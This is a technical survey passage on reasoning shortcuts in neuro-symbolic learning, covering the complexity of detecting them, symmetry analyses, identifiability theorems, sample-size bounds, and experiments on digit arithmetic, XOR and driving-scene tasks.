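Takemura and colleagues prove that deciding whether a task is shortcut-free is coNP-complete. If a task has a shortcut, a single example of one proves it, and a computer can check the example quickly. But unless P = NP, no algorithm can always confirm in polynomial time that a task has no shortcuts.

The proof converts any logical formula into a task whose shortcuts are the formula's satisfying assignments. Each variable of the formula gets two outputs and two labels, "true" and "false". The outputs can take the labels in either order, so every mapping assigns true or false to each variable. The intended mapping makes every variable true and always satisfies the constraints. Any other mapping satisfies them only if its assignment satisfies the formula.

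If "all true" satisfies the formula, it should correspond to a shortcut, but it already corresponds to the intended mapping. Adding a variable that must be false solves this, because "all true" then never satisfies the extended formula. For instance, the formula "*x*₁ or *x*₂" has three satisfying assignments and produces a task with three shortcuts. An unsatisfiable formula produces a task with no shortcuts, so a fast test for shortcuts would also be a fast test for satisfiability. Counting shortcuts is #P-complete, meaning it is as hard as counting satisfying assignments.

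A repair adds constraints that fix some outputs to their intended labels, and finding the smallest repair is NP-hard. Suppose an annotator can label whole images, each showing several digits, and there are no other constraints. Every digit then has to appear in at least one annotated image, and choosing the fewest images is the set cover problem, which is NP-hard.

These results concern the worst case, and ordinary tasks can be much easier. Takemura and colleagues ran clingo, a solver for logic programs, on eight benchmark tasks with up to 21 outputs, and each search took less than a second. However, they stopped each search at 10,000 mappings, and four of the tasks reached that limit when mappings could reuse labels. For those four, they also replaced the training data with two to eight made-up examples, which can leave more shortcuts than the full data would.

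They also tested a simple repair procedure that finds a shortcut, fixes one output that it gets wrong, and repeats. Each round fixes a new output, so the procedure can't take more rounds than there are outputs. Yet the paper reports that it failed after 100 rounds on CLE4EVR, which has 8 outputs, and on SDD-OIA, a synthetic driving task with 21. The program they ran must therefore differ from the procedure they describe. Takemura and colleagues link the SDD-OIA failure to the hardness of minimal repair, but that result is about finding the smallest repair, which this procedure doesn't try to do.

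The number of labels needed for a repair has simple bounds. Suppose there are *r* possible labels and *k* shortcuts, and a person can ask for the intended label of any output. Each answer has at most *r* possible values, so *q* answers can distinguish at most *r*^*q* mappings. Picking out the intended mapping from *k* + 1 candidates therefore takes at least

$$\lceil \log_r (k+1) \rceil$$

queries in the worst case. Asking about every output on which the valid mappings disagree is always enough.

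For the four-digit task, the lower bound is ⌈log₄ 8⌉ = 2 and the upper bound is 4. Two queries are enough. Learning that *n*₀ is 0 leaves only (0, 1, 2, 3) and (0, 2, 1, 3), and learning that *n*₁ is 1 leaves only the first. Asking about *n*₃ second would add no information, because the sum already determines it. A person can avoid this by always asking about the output on which the remaining candidates disagree most. No order needs four queries, because a bijection leaves only one label for the last output. The modulo-3 task needs one query, because any label determines the rotation.

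These numbers are small because each query determines how the network classifies every image of a digit. They don't apply to an unrestricted extractor, which can classify the same digit differently depending on what appears beside it.

### Concepts with different sets of values

The automorphism group of Takemura and colleagues applies the same permutation to every output, so all outputs need the same set of labels. In *Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries*, Xin Xu points out that the four non-digit benchmarks in their evaluation don't meet the definition's conditions. CLE4EVR, for example, consists of computer-generated scenes with two objects, each with one of two colours, three shapes, two materials and three sizes. A single permutation of labels makes no sense here until someone decides which colour corresponds to which shape, and the rules don't specify that.

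One way to force the definition to apply is to pad the attributes, giving each as many labels as the attribute with the most and numbering its values in the order a configuration file lists them. Xu tested this on the CLE4EVR rule that both objects must match in colour, shape and material. The rule ignores size, and with size left out, 2 × 3 × 2 = 12 combinations satisfy the rule and form 66 pairs.

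After padding, a permutation acts on the numbers 0, 1 and 2. It can't move 2, because that would give some objects a third colour, which doesn't exist. It can only swap 0 and 1, which swaps red with blue, rubber with metal and cube with star together, and leaves the third shape, a toroid, unchanged. This links the 12 solutions in six pairs. No symmetry appears to connect the other 60 of the 66 possible pairs (90.91 per cent). If the file lists the shapes in a different order, a different shape stays fixed, even though the rule is the same.

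Xu instead gives each position its own permutation of its values. The rule still forces the two objects to share one permutation of colours, one of shapes and one of materials, but these three permutations can now be chosen independently. This gives 2! × 3! × 2! = 24 symmetries, which connect all 12 solutions, so the unexplained share falls from 90.91 per cent to zero.

An intermediate option uses one permutation for each type of attribute and applies it to both objects. The table shows the percentage of solution pairs that no symmetry connects.

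| Permutations allowed | Size left out | Size included |
|---|---|---|
| One for everything, after padding | 90.91% | 99.07% |
| One for each type of attribute | 0% | 44.86% |
| One for each position | 0% | 0% |

The last two rows differ once size is included, because separate permutations can make two equal sizes unequal and a shared permutation can't. Xu relates the choice of permutations to the architecture. If the same network processes both objects, any relabelling it learns applies to both, so one permutation per type is appropriate. With separate networks, each position can have its own permutation per type. The padded result matches neither case. Xu's criticism is that the earlier paper doesn't explain how it fitted the different attributes into one set of labels, not that its shortcut counts for CLE4EVR are wrong.

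A task with no unexplained pairs can still have shortcuts, since each of the 12 solutions still has 11 alternatives that give the same label. A symmetry of one label class also may not be a shortcut for the whole task. In digit addition, the pairs with sum 2 are (0, 2), (1, 1) and (2, 0). Exchanging 0 and 1 in the first position, and 1 and 2 in the second, preserves this class, but it turns (0, 3) into (1, 3) and changes the sum from 3 to 4. A relabelling works as a remapping α for the task only if it preserves every label class, and for addition over all pairs of digits, only the identity does. Symmetry can therefore account for every alternative within each class even when the task has no shortcut of this kind.

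One special value can break the symmetry within a class, as 0 does in multiplication. Nineteen pairs of digits have product 0. In ten of them the first digit is 0, while every other first digit occurs only once. A symmetry has to preserve these frequencies, so it can't relabel 0 as anything else. The pairs fall into three orbits: (0, 0) alone, the nine pairs with only the first digit 0, and the nine with only the second digit 0. This is also the class in which Xu's trained multiplication models confused digits without changing the label, as a later section describes.

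### When symmetry explains every alternative

For yes-or-no concepts, Xu gives an exact answer to the question of when a class forms a single orbit. The only way to relabel such a concept is to flip it, so a symmetry is a list of concepts to flip. Flipping at least one concept always changes the combination. Different symmetries therefore turn a given combination into different results, and every orbit has exactly as many members as there are symmetries. If Φ is the set of solutions and Aut(Φ) its group of symmetries, the share of solution pairs that no symmetry connects is

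$$\rho = 1 - \frac{|\mathrm{Aut}(\Phi)| - 1}{|\Phi| - 1}.$$

This is zero exactly when there are as many symmetries as solutions. The solution set is then an affine coset, which means we can get every solution by starting from one and applying a set of flips that is closed under combination. Equivalently, the solution set is defined by a system of XOR equations.

XOR meets this condition. Two combinations have label 1, 01 and 10, and there are two symmetries, flipping neither bit and flipping both. Flipping both bits turns 01 into 10. The same holds for 00 and 11, which have label 0.

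Flipping bits is not a symmetry of OR, whose label is 0 for 00 and 1 for 01, 10 and 11. Flipping only the first bit turns 10 into 00, flipping only the second turns 01 into 00, and flipping both turns 11 into 00, so each flip changes a label from 1 to 0. There are three solutions but only one symmetry, the one that changes nothing, so ρ = 1 and symmetry explains none of the alternative solutions.

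The "stop" class in the driving example is an OR of "pedestrian" and "red light", so flips don't explain the car that confuses the two. Results are similar for the logic shared by SDD-OIA and BDD-OIA, a dataset of real driving scenes. Xu found that this logic has exactly two symmetries for every reachable combination of actions. One changes nothing, and the other flips "follow", a concept that the rules mention but that never affects the action. The largest class has 812,250 combinations of concept values, so ρ is 99.9999 per cent.

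A larger group of relabellings would explain more. Swapping "pedestrian" and "red light" leaves the driving rule unchanged, and allowing this swap connects a scene with only a pedestrian to one with only a red light, but not to one with both. *A homotopy-type-theoretic generalization of neurosymbolic inference* (Zhapa-Camacho and Hoehndorf, 2026) considers invertible relabellings of whole combinations that leave the label unchanged. If we allow every such relabelling, each label class becomes a single orbit, but being in the same orbit then means only having the same label, which we already knew. A group also excludes extractors that merge combinations, because a merge can't be undone. Of the 16 optimal maps for two-bit XOR, 12 merge combinations and so belong to no group of relabellings.

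Zhapa-Camacho and Hoehndorf use the group to make a model less confident about concepts that the labels can't determine. They average the model's concept probabilities over all the relabellings. An XOR model that is certain of 01 then gives 01 and 10 a probability of one half each, and its label predictions don't change. A model that had correctly learned to tell 01 from 10 would also lose that distinction.

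## When having no deterministic shortcut guarantees the right concepts

The counting formula covers only deterministic maps, so it leaves out any extractor that spreads probability over several concepts or assigns different concepts to neat and untidy versions of the same digit. A task with no deterministic shortcuts might still allow such an extractor to fit perfectly. Bortolotti and colleagues proved in 2025 that certain conditions rule this out. Their theorem covers models that learn their rules, and Marconato and colleagues restate it in their 2026 overview for models with given rules.

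The version for given rules assumes that each image determines its concepts, that each combination of concepts determines one label, and that the model uses the true rules. If the task has no deterministic shortcuts and the inference layer satisfies a condition called extremality, every model that reaches the maximum likelihood extracts the correct concepts from practically every training image. A designer who eliminates all deterministic shortcuts under these conditions therefore doesn't need to examine the uncertain extractors separately.

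### Extremality and the proof

Extremality concerns what the inference layer does when the extractor divides its probability between two combinations with different labels. Call them *c* and *c*′, with weights λ and 1 − λ, both above zero. The layer's confidence in its most likely label must then be lower than the higher of its confidences for *c* alone and for *c*′ alone:

$$\max_y \beta\big(\lambda c + (1-\lambda)c'\big)_y < \max\Big(\max_y \beta(c)_y,\; \max_y \beta(c')_y\Big).$$

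Here β(·)_*y* is the probability of label *y*. In digit addition, the pair (0, 1) gives the sum 1 and (0, 2) gives the sum 2, both with certainty. If the extractor assigns these pairs probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, a probabilistic layer assigns the sum 1 a probability of only 0.7.

The proof treats remappings as points in a geometric figure. For a single yes-or-no concept, α consists of two probabilities, that of reading a true 0 as a 1 and that of reading a true 1 as a 1. Both lie between 0 and 1, so the remappings fill a square. Its corners are the four deterministic maps (keep, flip, always 0, always 1), and every other point is a weighted average of corners. The centre, for example, is half "keep" and half "flip". With more combinations the figure has more dimensions, but its corners are still the deterministic maps. Bortolotti and colleagues call the figure a simplex, though strictly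 it is a product of simplices, one for each true combination.

A model that fits perfectly gives the correct label a probability of 1 on practically every image. By extremality, it can't divide its probability between combinations with different labels, because no label would then reach 1. So every combination to which it gives a positive probability for an image of *g* must have the same label as *g*. Choosing one of these combinations for each *g* produces a deterministic map that gets every label right. The model's remapping is an average of such maps, so if the identity is the only one, the average is the identity too. Marconato and colleagues had already shown in 2023 that, for probabilistic layers, every optimum is a mixture of deterministic optima.

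With given rules and an unrestricted extractor, few tasks have no deterministic shortcuts, as the product formula showed. One such task, described in the overview, has two bits and the label 2*c*₁ + *c*₂, which is different for each of the four combinations. Most tasks need a further restriction to rule out every deterministic shortcut, and that restriction can invalidate the proof.

A shared extractor, applied separately to each bit, can't produce every average of its deterministic maps. In two-bit XOR, for example, one map keeps both bits and another flips both. Averaging them means that 01 is read as 01 half the time and as 10 the other half. A shared extractor that misreads half the images of each bit would also sometimes read 01 as 00 or 11, because its errors on the two bits are independent.

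A more direct argument works for a shared extractor with a probabilistic layer. For each digit *d*, pick any value *a*(*d*) to which the extractor gives positive probability on a nonzero fraction of the images of *d*. If the handwriting in the two images is independent, then for any training pair of digits, both picked values sometimes have positive probability at once, so a perfect fit requires them to give the correct label. The map *a* is therefore a deterministic optimum. If the identity is the only deterministic optimum, the correct digit was the only value we could have picked for each *d*.

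Digit addition meets this condition if each digit sometimes appears next to itself, since

$$a(d) + a(d) = 2d \;\Rightarrow\; a(d) = d.$$

Bortolotti and colleagues used this task to check their theory. They trained DeepProbLog, a probabilistic neuro-symbolic predictor, on sums alone. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1, was 0.98 on the sums and 0.99 on the digits.

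### What fails without each condition

The first condition fails when parked vans hide pedestrians. Scenes with and without a hidden pedestrian look the same, so no extractor can be right about both. If there is a pedestrian behind 30 per cent of the vans, the most accurate output is a probability of 0.3 for "pedestrian". No network can then produce the identity remapping, so the theorem doesn't apply.

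The second condition is that each combination determines one label. Suppose a traffic light is green, amber or red, and the drivers in the training data always go on green, always stop on red, and stop on amber 60 per cent of the time. The only deterministic map that reproduces these frequencies is the identity. But a model that gives an amber light a 0.6 probability of being red and a 0.4 probability of being green fits the data equally well. The task therefore has a shortcut even though it has no deterministic one.

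Marconato and colleagues also noted in 2023 that, when the rules are non-deterministic, all the optima may be non-deterministic too. This happens here if the model has no concept for amber. Neither "red" nor "green" alone gives a 60 per cent chance of stopping, so only a mixture of the two fits.

The missing amber concept is also an example of an inadequate vocabulary. The concepts must account for everything in the image that affects the label. If the rules mention only pedestrians and red lights, but the drivers also stop at stop signs, the model can fit the labels only by reporting a pedestrian or a red light at every stop sign. Bortolotti and colleagues warn that a small vocabulary may not determine the label, and that the image may not determine concepts that are chosen too arbitrarily.

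They add that a finer vocabulary can increase the number of shortcuts. Splitting "pedestrian" into "adult" and "child" lets the model confuse the two, because the driving rule is the same for both. Merging concepts has the opposite effect. With the single concept "reason to stop", the driving task has no shortcuts, but the concept only copies the label and explains nothing. The absence of shortcuts is therefore not evidence that the concepts are useful.

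If the rules are wrong, the model can have a single optimum that is also wrong. Suppose the true label is 2*c*₁ + *c*₂, but an engineer writes *c*₁ + 2*c*₂ by mistake. The model can still predict every label, but only by swapping the two bits in every image. Neither the fit nor a comparison of several trained models would reveal the mistake, because all of them would swap the bits.

Extremality fails for some kinds of fuzzy logic. Łukasiewicz logic defines the truth of "A or B" as the sum of the two truth values, capped at 1. Suppose a shared extractor reads two bits, the label is their OR, and the training data contain only 00 and 11. The only deterministic solution is the correct one, because the extractor must read 0 as 0 to get the label for 00 right and 1 as 1 to get the label for 11 right. But an extractor that gives every 1 a truth value of 0.5 also fits perfectly, since 0.5 + 0.5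 = 1. A probabilistic layer would give the label for 11 a probability of only 0.75, so training would keep correcting the extractor.

Marconato and colleagues gave a fuzzy-logic counterexample of their own in 2023. Their 2026 overview states that extremality holds for fuzzy predictors whose operators are t-norms and t-conorms, the standard generalisations of "and" and "or". This claim is too broad, because the Łukasiewicz operators belong to this family and extremality can fail for them.

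The theorem also assumes unlimited data and a network that can compute any function. A network that is too small may never reach the maximum likelihood, and the theorem then guarantees nothing about its concepts. When data is limited, a large network trained on a particular pair of 7s only once can label one as a 6 and the other as an 8 and still get the sum of 14. The argument for digit addition rules this out only if the training data includes many different pairs of 7s or the network already tends to label similar images alike.

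### How much the labels can reveal from a finite sample

Statistical learning theory deals with models that are trained on a limited number of examples and may not fit them perfectly. The aim here is to bound concept risk (the expected error on concepts) in terms of label risk (the expected error on labels), so that concept risk is small whenever label risk is small.

Yang, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Analysis for Abductive Learning and Neural-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts*, start from the average number of concept combinations that a label excludes, which they call the complexity of the knowledge base:

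$$D = \mathbb{E}_y\big[\text{number of combinations } c \text{ with } \beta^*(c) \neq y\big].$$

In the driving task with two concepts, "go" excludes three of the four combinations and "stop" excludes one, so *D* is 2 if each action is the label of half the images. The same rules can give a different *D* on other data because the average depends on how often each label occurs. *D* is at most one less than the number of combinations, and it reaches this maximum when every label that occurs allows only one combination.

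Yang and colleagues prove that if *D* is any lower and the extractor is unrestricted, some extractor has a label risk of zero and an infinite concept risk. The concept risk can be infinite because they measure error as the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the true combination. Giving the true combination a probability of zero for even one image in a thousand makes the risk infinite. The theorem therefore shows that a low label risk can't limit concept risk measured this way, but it doesn't show that most concepts will be wrong.

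The measure also does not depend on the extractor's architecture. In digit addition with all 100 pairs equally common, an average of 6.7 pairs are consistent with a given sum, so *D* is 93.3, below the maximum of 99. An unrestricted extractor can therefore have infinite concept risk on this task, while an extractor shared between the two digits has no shortcuts.

To obtain a finite bound, Yang and colleagues restrict the extractor's probabilities. One restriction, which models label smoothing, limits how much more likely the model can make one combination than another. The other, which models pre-training on labelled concepts, limits the probability of every wrong combination. With |𝒞| for the number of combinations, both lead to a bound of the form

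$$\mathbb{E}\,[\text{concept risk} - \text{label risk}] \le \tfrac{1}{2}\ln(|\mathcal{C}| - D) + \gamma,$$

where γ depends on how strict the limit is. For a finite sample of *N* examples, the bound has additional terms for the complexity of the network and for sampling error, which shrinks in proportion to 1/√*N*. More data doesn't reduce γ or the gap between |𝒞| and *D*.

Bounding the damage does not ensure that the model learns the right concepts, as two-bit XOR shows. Suppose no combination of bits may be more than nine times as likely as another. For an image of 00, the correct extractor can then assign a probability of at most 9/12 to 00, with 1/12 for each of the other combinations. The extractor that flips both bits assigns 9/12 to 11 instead. Both give the correct label a probability of 10/12, so training still does not favor the correct extractor. Smoothing only reduces the flipped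 extractor's concept risk from infinity to ln 12, or about 2.5. The pre-training restriction can exclude the flipped extractor, but only by assuming that the model already gives wrong combinations little probability.

### Sample sizes for shared extractors

*On Learning Latent Models with Multi-Instance Weak Supervision* (Wang, Tsamoura and Roth, 2023) gives a stronger result for a shared extractor that reads *k* images. The result assumes that the images are drawn independently from the same distribution, so any symbol that occurs at all will sometimes occur in all *k* positions. Its condition, which the overview calls *k*-unambiguity, is that *k* copies of one symbol never have the same label as *k* copies of another. For two images, addition and multiplication satisfy this condition because 2*d* and *d*² are different for every digit *d*. XOR doesn't, because 00 and 11 both have the label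 0.

Under this condition, concept risk is at most of the order of the *k*-th root of label risk, with both risks now measured as the share of wrong answers:

$$R_{\text{concept}} \le O\big(R_{\text{label}}^{1/k}\big) \quad \text{as } R_{\text{label}} \to 0.$$

Adding two digits shows where the square root comes from. Suppose a share *q* of all images are 7s that the network reads as 8s. Two independent images both belong to this group with probability *q*², and the model then gives their sum as 16 instead of 14. The label risk is therefore at least *q*², so *q* is at most the square root of the label risk. A label risk of 1 per cent allows this confusion to affect up to 10 per cent of images.

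The guaranteed sample size is correspondingly large. For *r* possible symbols and a target concept risk of ε, it grows in proportion to

$$\frac{r^{2k-2}}{\epsilon^k},$$

apart from logarithmic factors and a factor for the complexity of the network. For two digits and a target of 1 per cent, this expression equals one million.

Addition needs far fewer examples, because misreading exactly one of the digits always makes the sum wrong, a property Wang and colleagues call 1-unambiguity. If the network misreads 10 per cent of images, it misreads exactly one digit of a pair with probability 2 × 0.1 × 0.9, so at least 18 per cent of the sums are wrong. Together with *k*-unambiguity, 1-unambiguity makes concept risk at most proportional to label risk and replaces the expression above with 1/ε, which is 100 for the same target. Multiplication lacks 1-unambiguity, because misreading a 3 next to a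 0 leaves the product at 0.

Neither property replaces the other. In XOR, misreading exactly one bit always changes the label, so the task is 1-unambiguous. But an extractor that flips every bit still gets every label right, so it has a label risk of 0 and a concept risk of 1.

Wang and colleagues prove that *k*-unambiguity is necessary as well as sufficient, but only if learning has to succeed for every possible distribution of images. One such distribution always produces the same image, so the only labels are those of identical symbols. With more varied data, a task can be learnable without being *k*-unambiguous. Suppose the label is whether the first digit is larger than the second, and all pairs occur. Identical digits always have the label "no", so the rule is not *k*-unambiguous. But a shared extractor can fit all the labels only if it preserves the order of the ten digits, and only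 the identity does so.

He and Li object that repeating one symbol often doesn't produce a valid input. For instance, a row of handwritten plus signs is not a formula and has no value. Their own criterion is that the constraint problem from the previous section has a single solution. This doesn't require inputs that repeat one symbol, but it assumes that the network already groups images of the same symbol together and keeps different symbols apart, which pre-training may encourage. The network then only has to learn which name belongs to which group.

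This assumption makes the required sample much smaller. If every combination that can occur has a probability of at least κ, and there are *B* such combinations, the concept error is at most ε once

$$N > \frac{1}{\kappa}\ln\frac{B}{\epsilon}.$$

If all 100 pairs of digits are equally common and the target is 1 per cent, the bound is about 920 examples. This is essentially the number needed to see every pair at least once. The bound has no term for the complexity of the network because the assumption already covers learning to recognise the symbols.

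He and Li also tested whether two tasks that are ambiguous on their own can together determine the digits. The labels were the remainders of the sum after division by two different numbers. When those numbers are 2 and 3, the model can swap 0 with 6, 1 with 7, 2 with 8 or 3 with 9, because adding or subtracting 6 changes neither remainder. This leaves eight of the ten digits uncertain.

The solution is unique when the divisors are 3 and 4. Pairs of identical digits ensure that the model can misread a digit only by 6. It must therefore read 4 and 5 correctly, since adding or subtracting 6 takes them outside the range of digits. The model's reading of any digit paired with a 4 must then have the correct remainder after division by 4, which rules out an error of 6. When He and Li trained networks on MNIST digits, concept accuracy was consistent with these predictions.

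### Infinite data, samples and where the results agree

The zero-count theorem, the infinite gap that Yang and colleagues prove, and He and Li's bound on the error when a task has several solutions all concern unlimited data. The sample sizes of Wang and colleagues and of He and Li, and the finite-sample bounds of Yang and colleagues, apply to finite data. The bounds that relate concept risk to label risk also cover models that fit the labels imperfectly, while the zero-count theorem requires the exact maximum. Marconato and colleagues regard a theory that combines the two approaches as an open problem.

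Under both approaches, even unlimited data can't determine the concepts if several combinations share a label and nothing restricts the extractor. For shared extractors, we can compare the three criteria on particular tasks.

| Task for a shared extractor | Deterministic shortcuts | Is the rule *k*-unambiguous? | Is the solution unique if the network can't merge symbols? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, all pairs | 0 | yes | yes |
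| Two-bit XOR, all pairs | 1 | no | no |
| Remainder of the sum after division by 9, all pairs | 3 | no | no |
| Which digit is larger, all pairs | 0 | no | yes |
| MNIST-Half | 2 | yes | yes |
| Addition, only 0 + 6, 2 + 8, 4 + 6, 4 + 8, 1 + 5, 3 + 7, 1 + 9 and 3 + 9 | 35 | yes | no |

The criteria agree on the first three tasks, where all pairs occur. They disagree on the others because they make different assumptions about the data and the network. MNIST-Half has a unique solution by He and Li's criterion only because both of its shortcuts merge two digits, and their assumption about the network rules out such merging. Addition is *k*-unambiguous in the last two rows as well, but Wang and colleagues' guarantee doesn't apply there because the two digits aren't drawn independently in either task.

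The counting formula also includes shortcuts that get concepts wrong only on combinations absent from training. These shortcuts do not raise concept risk, which is an average over the training distribution. A low concept risk therefore guarantees the right concepts only on combinations that appear in training.

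## Which shortcuts trained models learn

The counting formula gives every optimal remapping the same weight. We could use the count to predict what a model learns only if training picked one of the optima at random. An unrestricted extractor would then learn the correct concepts for two-bit XOR one time in 16, and for digit addition one time in 4.7 × 10⁷⁸. In experiments, however, some solutions turn up far more often than they would by random choice, and others far less often.

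### Training on every combination

In 2023, Marconato and colleagues tested DeepProbLog and two methods that penalise a network when its outputs break the rules: Semantic Loss, which measures violations with probabilities, and Logic Tensor Networks, which use fuzzy logic. The tasks were digit addition and three-bit XOR, in which the network received the bits themselves instead of images. Both training sets contained every combination of concepts. For each method, the researchers trained models until 30 had reached a likelihood of at least 0.95, then counted those that had learned a shortcut.

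| Extractor | XOR, all three methods | Addition, DeepProbLog | Addition, Semantic Loss | Addition, Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | 100% | 96.7% | 82.9% | 100% |
| Architecturally disentangled | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

(No share of exactly 30 runs equals 82.9 per cent, though 29 out of 35 does, so the number of runs behind that figure was probably different.)

The second row matches the count, since a shared extractor has no shortcuts on either task. In the first row, 100 per cent is expected for XOR, where 65,535 of the 65,536 optima are shortcuts. On the addition task, a random choice among the 10⁷⁸ solutions would almost never give the correct digits, but DeepProbLog found them in about one run in 30 and Semantic Loss in about one in six. A plausible reason is that images of the same digit look alike. A network can more easily learn to read every 7 the same way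 than to read it differently depending on the digit beside it, which most of the solutions require.

When nothing distinguishes the solutions, random choice is a good model of which one a network learns. In *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption*, van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2025) trained a shared extractor on two-bit XOR, which has one correct solution and one shortcut, the flip. All 20 runs learned to predict the label, and 11 of them learned the flip. Exchanging the names 0 and 1 turns either solution into the other, so a randomly initialised network is equally likely to learn either one.

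### Biased data and driving scenes

The 2023 paper also reports results for shared extractors trained on the task that never pairs an even digit with an odd one. Without any remedy, label F1 was 99.3% for Semantic Loss, 98.1% for Logic Tensor Networks and 85.1% for DeepProbLog, while concept F1 was at most 0.3% for all three.

These concept scores are lower than random choice would predict. The task has six solutions for the even digits and six for the odd ones, and a wrong solution misreads all five digits in its half. Ten runs of Logic Tensor Networks gave 20 chances to get a half right, so random choice would have succeeded about three times. The average of 0.3 per cent is too low for even one success. An 8 can be read as anything from 3 to 8, and a 9 as anything from 4 to 9, so the correct solution is at the end of both ranges. This may make it hard to reach, because a network that starts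 with evenly spread guesses may settle nearer the middle.

The researchers then added remedies, alone and in combination. One remedy, an entropy term, rewards the model for using all ten digits equally often across the data. The table gives concept F1.

| Remedy | DeepProbLog | Semantic Loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Reconstruction | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
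| Entropy | 0.1 | 0.1 | 53.9 |
| Concept labels | 0.1 | 21.5 | 0.2 |
| Reconstruction and concept labels | 1.9 | 61.5 | 0.2 |
| Entropy and concept labels | 88.0 | 41.5 | 98.6 |
| All three | 96.2 | 47.2 | 98.5 |

No single remedy works for every method, and the best combination for Semantic Loss barely helps the other two. The number of deterministic shortcuts is the same for all three methods, so it can't explain these differences. Concept labels alone had no visible effect on two of the methods, even though two labelled digits should be enough for this task. Marconato and colleagues suggest that Semantic Loss behaves differently because it predicts labels with a separate neural layer, which gives it more freedom.

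In a second task, the models saw only three pairs of digits and had to predict each pair's sum, product or both. Concept F1 was zero for all methods when they learned addition alone, and between 37.6 and 78.1 when they learned multiplication alone. Even with these higher scores, two of the methods never read one particular digit correctly. Learning both operations together raised concept F1 to at least 98.3 for every method.

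On the real driving scenes of BDD-OIA, where the labels are four actions, DeepProbLog reached a label F1 of 71.4 and a concept F1 of 39.4. Adding concept labels raised concept F1 to 60.5 but lowered label F1 to 68.2. Adding only the entropy term gave a label F1 of 72.1 and a concept F1 of 48.1. A fair target for concept F1 on this dataset is therefore about 60 rather than 100, partly because some of the annotations are poor. These models fit the labels too loosely to count as shortcuts in the strict sense.

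For some actions, DeepProbLog mapped every true combination of concepts to a single learned combination. Such collapses are a tiny fraction of the maps counted. The class of 280 stopping combinations has 280²⁸⁰ label-preserving maps, and only 280 of these send the whole class to one combination. Marconato and colleagues saw similar collapses in the unrestricted models of their first experiment. A network that can predict the label needs only one fixed combination per label to satisfy the rules, which is simpler to learn than distinguishing the scenes within a class.

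### What the rules permit, the architecture allows and training picks

*Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries* looks at single errors instead of whole remappings. Xu trained one shared network per run on pairs of digit images, with only the sum or only the product as the label. Xu did ten runs for each operation, training each on 6,000 random pairs and testing all of them on the same 2,000 pairs. Xu counts an error as a shortcut if the model misreads at least one digit but still gets the label right.

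The models were about 97 per cent correct. In 20,000 tests of addition, every error in reading the digits also changed the sum. In 20,000 tests of multiplication there were 94 shortcuts, all with a true product of 0. In 66 of them the model read the zero correctly but misread the other digit as a different nonzero digit, such as reading (0, 1) as (0, 3). In most of the rest, it misread the other digit as a second zero.

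The training loss explains the location. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the probabilities that the model gives to a zero in the first and second image, the probability of a zero product is

$$P(\text{product} = 0) = 1 - (1 - p_1)(1 - p_2).$$

Once *p*₁ is 0.99, this probability lies between 0.99 and 1 however the model reads the second image, so training hardly corrects that reading. For any other product, a single misreading changes the label, so the label stays correct only if two errors cancel, as when the model reads 2 × 6 as 3 × 4.

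Xu tested this explanation by relabelling the digits in the multiplication rule so that 7 took over the role of 0. After retraining, all 33 shortcuts occurred where the result was 7. The rule, rather than anything special about images of zeros, therefore determines where these errors occur.

The rule explains less about how often the shortcuts occur than about where they occur. Xu simulated models that misread each image independently, at the error rates measured for the trained models. In the simulation, 99.9 per cent of the shortcuts also occurred at product 0, but there were only 6.2 per run, compared with 9.4 in the trained models. Neither an entropy penalty on the unconstrained digit nor concept labels for a quarter of the training pairs whose product was 0 lowered the rate.

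We can now separate three things that a count runs together.

The rules determine which wrong readings keep the label correct. A sum of 9 permits ten pairs of digits, so each true pair has nine alternatives. At 48 of the 49 sums and products with more than one solution (all but product 0), relabelling each position separately can turn any solution into any other. The models produced no shortcuts at these 48 in 34,800 tests. This symmetry guaranteed only that such a relabelling would connect any shortcut there to the true solution, not that there would be no shortcuts.

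A shared network must relabel both positions the same way, so no relabelling can turn (1, 1) into (0, 2). With this restriction, 12 of the 48 levels (the even sums from 2 to 16 and the products 4, 9, 16 and 36) also have solutions that no symmetry connects. The models produced no shortcuts at any of these 12. When Xu gave each position its own network, all 101 multiplication shortcuts were again at product 0, and the 12 levels still had none. Addition produced one shortcut, a (2, 7) read as (7, 2).

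Training produces only some of the errors that the rules and the architecture allow. Here, errors remained where one correct zero was enough to guarantee the right label, but not where getting the label right required two coordinated mistakes.

Multiplication over all pairs has no deterministic shortcuts for a shared extractor, because *d*² is different for every digit *d*. This count of zero covers only systematic remappings by models that fit perfectly, so the 94 errors don't contradict it. They show that a trained model can get a label right from wrong concepts even without a deterministic shortcut, although here this happened in only 2.5 per cent of the tests with a zero product.

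### Why models are certain of wrong concepts

A model that can't distinguish two concept assignments should ideally give each some probability. Most neuro-symbolic predictors can't do this, because they treat concepts as independent given the input. The extractor outputs one probability per concept and the model multiplies them, which makes the sum over concept combinations much faster to compute.

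When an image pair shows 0 and 1 in two-bit XOR with a shared extractor, the labels can't distinguish the correct reading, (0, 1), from the flipped one, (1, 0). A model should therefore give each reading a probability of 0.5, which makes each bit a 1 with probability 0.5. But a model that treats the bits as independent multiplies their probabilities, so it gives 0.25 to each of (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1). Two of these have the wrong label, so the model would predict the correct label with a probability of only 0.5. As van Krieken and colleagues point out, no independent model can express "either (0, 1) or (1, 0)".

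The algebra shows how strictly the label forces certainty. Let *p* and *q* be the probabilities that the first and second bits are 1. The probability of label 1 is *p*(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *p*), and it equals 1 only if

$$pq + (1-p)(1-q) = 0.$$

Both terms must be zero, so one bit must be 1 with certainty and the other 0 with certainty. A model that fits perfectly must therefore assign probability 1 to one of the two readings, and which one depends on chance. The driving rule has a similar effect. An independent model can predict a stop with certainty only if it assigns probability 1 to the pedestrian or to the red light, so it can't represent certainty that at least one is present along with uncertainty about which.

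van Krieken and colleagues prove that an independent model can spread probability over all the alternatives only if they fix the values of some concepts and leave the others completely free. This holds if the label is simply the first bit, which leaves the second unconstrained. Few useful rules have this form.

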